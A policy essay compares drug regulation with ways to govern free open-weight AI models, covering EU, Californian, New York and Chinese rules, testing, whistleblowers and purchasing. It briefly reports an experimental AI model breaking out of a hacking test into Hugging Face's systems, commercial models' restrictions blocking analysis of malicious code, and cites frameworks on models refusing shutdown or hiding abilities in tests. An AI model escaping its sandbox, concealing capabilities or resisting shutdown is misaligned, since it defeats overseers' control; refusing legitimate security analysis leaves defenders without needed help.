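Most of the tools that regulators and buyers have used on drug makers are weaker against AI developers that post their models online for free. A government can block imports from a foreign drug factory it distrusts, but it can't stop people from downloading a file, and the developer may have no office, staff or sales in the country. Independent testing is an exception, because anyone can examine a model whose weights are public.

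### How well the comparison holds

The FDA must approve a generic drug before anyone can sell it. But none of the American or European AI laws described below requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so a regulator may first see an open-weight model when it becomes public.

A generic drug also has a reference product, the original, which regulators have already found safe and effective. No regulator has found a leader's model safe, so matching it would be little evidence that a follower's model is safe. There is no agreed safety test either. Japan's AI Safety Institute raised GLM-5.3's score for writing attack code almost fourteenfold by changing three settings in its own software. Under a law that set a maximum score, the model might have passed after the first run and been banned after the second.

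TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards, notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. Unlike tablets missed in a drug recall, the remaining copies don't expire.

Buyers of AI also have different incentives from buyers of drugs. A pharmacy or hospital that buys bad tablets has to answer to the patients who take them, but much of the harm from AI falls on people who never chose the model. Giving buyers better information will therefore probably achieve less with AI than it could with drugs.

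In other ways AI is easier to check. The FDA needs access to a factory and has often given weeks of notice, but outsiders can test downloaded weights without asking the developer. Every copy is identical until someone modifies it, so one test covers them all, whereas a tablet that passes testing is weak evidence about next year's batch. A developer would also struggle to switch samples as Bolar did, because testers can compare the digital fingerprint of the file they tested with that of the published version.

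Testing a model costs much less than building one, so a government can test models even if its country has no leading laboratory. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, points out that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, but evaluating its risks doesn't.

However, outsiders can't tell from the weights what the developer knew about the risks or which tests it skipped. And if they first test a model after its release, a bad result comes too late to keep the weights private.

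| Mechanism | Record with drugs | AI version | Does it exist? | Reach over a foreign developer of free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access conditions | Some banned factories made repairs | Safety duties for models offered locally | Yes, with high thresholds | Weak if it has no local revenue |
| Unannounced checks of records | Found far more faults | Inspectors read test and training logs | Legal powers in the EU, but no programme of surprise visits | Needs its home government's help |
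| Independent testing | Found large differences between suppliers | Public testers run the model | Yes, often after release | Strong, even without consent |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposed major frauds | Protection for staff who report risks | Yes, in California and the EU | Weak |
| Ratings | Changed what people said they would choose | A safety score for each named model | Partly | Easy to rate, harder to influence |
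| Purchasing rules | Sharply raised the share of tested drugs in China | Buyers and hosts require good test results | Mostly as bans on particular developers | Indirect, through customers and hosts |

### Conditions for entering the market

The closest AI equivalent to an import ban is a law that imposes obligations on any developer whose model is available in a territory. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

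| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of others that the European Commission designates | Test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model, report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report incidents | From January 2026 |
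| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same companies as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The number of operations used in training is a poor way to identify dangerous low-cost followers, because they reach abilities similar to the leaders' with less computation. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold and about 4% of the American ones. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. Six months after a leader trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, a follower could match it with about 0.87 × 10²⁶ and stay below the threshold.

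The revenue threshold exempts more followers. In California, a company that passes the computing threshold but earns under $500 million has to publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. A start-up that gives away its best model could stay below $500 million for years.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering low-cost followers, because it included any model distilled from a covered model if the computing cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's R1, with a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, might narrowly have qualified. But a regulator would have had to prove the distillation, and the best evidence is in the follower's own records. The amended law's revenue threshold would exempt small followers from its main duties anyway.

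European law is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a serious risk based on its abilities or number of users. Otherwise, the developer of an open-weight model below the threshold has few duties. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, but it is exempt from most of the documentation required for closed models.

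The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Signing is weak evidence of good practice, because Mistral signed but still had no published safety framework in June 2026 and came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

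The AI Act applies to any developer, foreign or European, that puts a model on the European market, even as a free download. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. But a company with no European assets may not pay the fine, and a recall order won't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The rules should therefore work better on Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad, than on a small laboratory that only publishes weights.

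### What China requires

China's government has much more power over DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax than any foreign regulator does. Since 2023, it has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. This requirement is the closest any of these systems comes to drug approval, but it deals mostly with content and doesn't apply to services offered only abroad.

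On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of tools that help find software flaws. The government took comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, according to 凤凰网.

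These rules apply only lightly to open weights. Under the draft, a company that publishes a controlled model would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Selling access to a model through a website or app would not count as exporting it. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement. The ministry says registration is meant to show what companies want to export and to prevent export risks. Registration is therefore much less demanding than testing a model's safeguards.

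According to 玉渊谭天, the draft's numerical criteria include more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. The ability criterion gives the draft one advantage over the American laws, because it can cover a model however cheaply its developer built it.

Just after the draft appeared, on 24 October, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Moonshot must have chosen the training data before the draft came out, so the published draft can't have caused the decision. But officials had been working on the rules since the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies, so Moonshot may have expected them.

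Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. A follower can nearly always meet that aim because its models are behind the frontier. But its published weights could still give attackers abilities that they can otherwise get only through a leader's monitored service.

TC260 released its framework on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework covers a wider range of dangers, including AI making complex cyberattacks easier and models refusing to shut down or hiding what they can do during tests. But it is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

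Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China's government could set stricter rules for riskier open models. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess such models, according to AI Safety in China. They would sort models by ability and by how widely they could spread. The scholars see no urgent need to regulate open models yet, but they say that a jump in ability could quickly change that, and that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks.

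Strict limits on publishing weights would hurt the followers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that open releases attract investors and talent, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve all their users themselves. A government that wants these companies to succeed has a reason to avoid placing strict conditions on releases.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

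A regulator that can't reach a developer in Beijing can still regulate local companies that build products on the developer's model. For example, under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, if a developer clearly excludes Europe from its model's distribution, a European company that builds the model into a product there takes on the developer's duties.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a rule that applies only to local companies can lower safety. In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system and decides how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

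Suppose the product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and each company gets half. The developer brings safety from zero to *b*₀ at a cost of *b*₀², and the specialist raises it to *b*₁ at a cost of (*b*₁ − *b*₀)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the safety level, because beyond that point an extra unit of safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

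Now suppose the law, in order to raise safety, requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5. The developer can then do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The specialist pays 0.16 and receives 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer receives 0.2 at no cost, which is more than it earned before. The rule therefore lowers safety to 0.4.

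The table applies the formulas of Laufer and colleagues to other rules, with the same costs and an equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
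| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a rule for the specialist backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above it, the product must be safer than it was without the rule, although the specialist does most of the safety work. When the law sets suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. This is because each company wanted the other to do more but couldn't rely on a promise, whereas the legal minimums are binding.

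Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some minimum for the specialist that backfires if the two companies share revenue. In their example with three specialists, whose products vary in both performance and safety, a minimum that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

The danger of a minimum safety standard backfiring is smaller when a developer gives its weights away. It gets little or none of the revenue from products that others build with them, so in this model it does little safety work to begin with. If it received a tenth of the revenue, only minimums between 0.475 and 0.5 would backfire, and safety could fall by at most 5%, compared with 25% if it received half.

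The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. They pay little to prevent harm to strangers, so companies do less voluntary work to prevent that kind of harm, and a weak rule has less of it to displace. A regulator that can reach only local companies should still set the minimum above what the market provides, and put duties on the developer too wherever it can. Even then, a rule for companies that sell products won't affect an attacker who runs the weights privately.

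### Looking inside the company

Unannounced inspections of Indian drug factories found far more serious faults than announced ones. An inspector of AI developers would check records of safety tests to see whether the developer deleted bad results and whether it released the version it tested. Raw logs would be more useful than a summary, because a developer that wanted its model to look harmless could choose not to correct a fault like the one in Japan's first test, and the published score would not show it.

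The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The FDA has used demands for records effectively, but it can ban a company's drugs if the company refuses. The Commission has less leverage over a developer that earns nothing in Europe. Only the Chinese government could send inspectors to DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou without warning.

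China has already tried a suitable method on drug makers. In 2015 it let them withdraw doubtful trial data without penalty, then began inspections. Most of the withdrawals came after the deadline, when companies could see that the inspections were real. For AI, the government could ask developers to certify their safety test results before publishing weights, then check a few at random. It would first have to require the tests, since most Chinese releases have no published results.

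Whistleblowers exposed misconduct at Ranbaxy, and they could also expose problems at AI developers that outsiders can't find by examining a model's weights. SB 53 bars retaliation against whistleblowers who work on catastrophic risks, but only at companies above its computing threshold. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission accepts anonymous reports. Neither law can stop a company in China from dismissing an employee there for speaking up.

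A reward like Thakur's, which came out of money the American government recovered, would be hard to offer to whistleblowers at developers that release their model weights for free. The government hasn't paid these developers for the model, so there may be nothing to recover. A government could pay rewards from its own budget, but no one has yet tested whether that would bring in useful reports about AI.

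### Testing before the weights are public

CAISI, UK AISI and Japan's institute have shown that governments can find weak safeguards without a follower's help. They could do more good by testing before release, while the developer can still fix the model or withhold the weights, but this would require the developer's consent or an order from its government. A two-week test would add little to a follower's lag of several months, though a start-up short of money might still resent the delay.

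China already has a possible tester in the state-backed CAICT, which added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new AI safety group, has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's test results. If they did, a Chinese developer could satisfy several governments with one test, much as poor countries rely on the World Health Organization's review of medicines.

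Recognition would require agreement on what to test. Chinese evaluators have put more weight on compliance with domestic rules and values, and a European hospital could not learn anything about a model's hacking ability from a pass on political content. Hacking and biology would be a better place to start, because no government wants AI to give criminals these abilities.

Testers also have to examine a model with the tools an attacker would use. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who said that much of the danger lies in the surrounding software, which lets a model run code and act by itself. A model that only writes worrying answers in a chat may be able to break into a network once it has that software. A test on release day can't cover tools built a year later, so testers would have to retest widely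 used models.

### Giving buyers a reason to care

A bad test result changes little unless it has consequences. China's order to retest old generic drugs had no visible effect until hospitals' bulk purchasing depended on the results. The AI equivalent would be a rule that governments and large companies buy only models that have passed an independent test, whoever made them.

Current purchasing rules mostly judge models by their country of origin rather than their safety. Lawfare reports that an American defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This may be sensible protection against espionage, but it gives DeepSeek no reason to improve its safeguards, since a safer DeepSeek model would still be banned.

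Ratings could help buyers who have no testers of their own. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, but a hospital choosing a model needs a grade for that model, with separate scores for the weights alone and for the version with filters. CAICT's results mostly leave out the models' names, so buyers can't use them to reward the developers that did the safety work.

In the drug experiment, people were choosing pills they might take themselves. AI buyers have less reason to avoid a model that scores poorly because it helps attackers, so ratings for dangers to third parties need to be backed by a purchasing rule.

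Companies that host models are promising targets for such a rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has roughly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, holding them in memory takes at least 38 Nvidia H100 chips. Few users own that many, so most will rent access from a host, which can add filters, watch for misuse and stop offering a model that fails a test. AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese industry alliance is already focusing on cloud providers to make AI agents safer.

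Hosts could also make a free model's developer care about its test results. Even if it earns nothing from downloads, a developer that wants its model to become popular loses users and attention if the large hosts refuse the model. The rule wouldn't stop a well-organised criminal group, which could run the weights without filters on 38 chips for about $114 an hour, at $3 per chip-hour. Models that could do severe damage in such hands have to be tested before release.

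The most promising approach is therefore to combine named, independent tests before release with purchasing and hosting rules that depend on the results. Experience with drug regulation supports linking tests to sales, but nobody has tried this combination on AI developers. It would work much better with China's cooperation, because foreign buyers can reward a follower for taking the test but can't make it delay release until the results are in.

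### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Small developers can object that safety rules favour their largest competitors, because much of the cost of complying is the same for every company. If the tests and paperwork for a model cost $5 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. A leading developer could welcome a rule that costs it little and drives out a cheaper rival, then raise its prices.

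Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere. Stoica also questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Besides setting prices, those companies would decide who may use the best AI and for what.

Open models can also improve safety. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A rule that removed all such models would have left Hugging Face less able to investigate the attack.

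The American laws address the objection by exempting companies with low revenue or little computing power. This protects small competitors but also exempts a cheap model that can attack networks. A better approach is to base duties on what a model can do and how its developer releases it, then make compliance cheaper. If public testers did most of the testing and the $5 million in the example fell to $500,000, the smaller company would pay 1% of its revenue.

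The Hatch-Waxman Act let generic drug makers rely on the original drug's trials but still required them to meet the quality rules. Governments could similarly help AI followers by paying leading AI developers to share their test methods and safeguards, except for details that could help attackers.

Sharing can't remove every cost. If a test finds a serious danger, the developer has to delay the model or withhold its weights, and a rich company can survive that more easily than a poor one. But a dangerous model is no less harmful when its developer is short of money. Small drug makers must follow the same rules on clean equipment as large ones, and generics still account for about 90% of American prescriptions.
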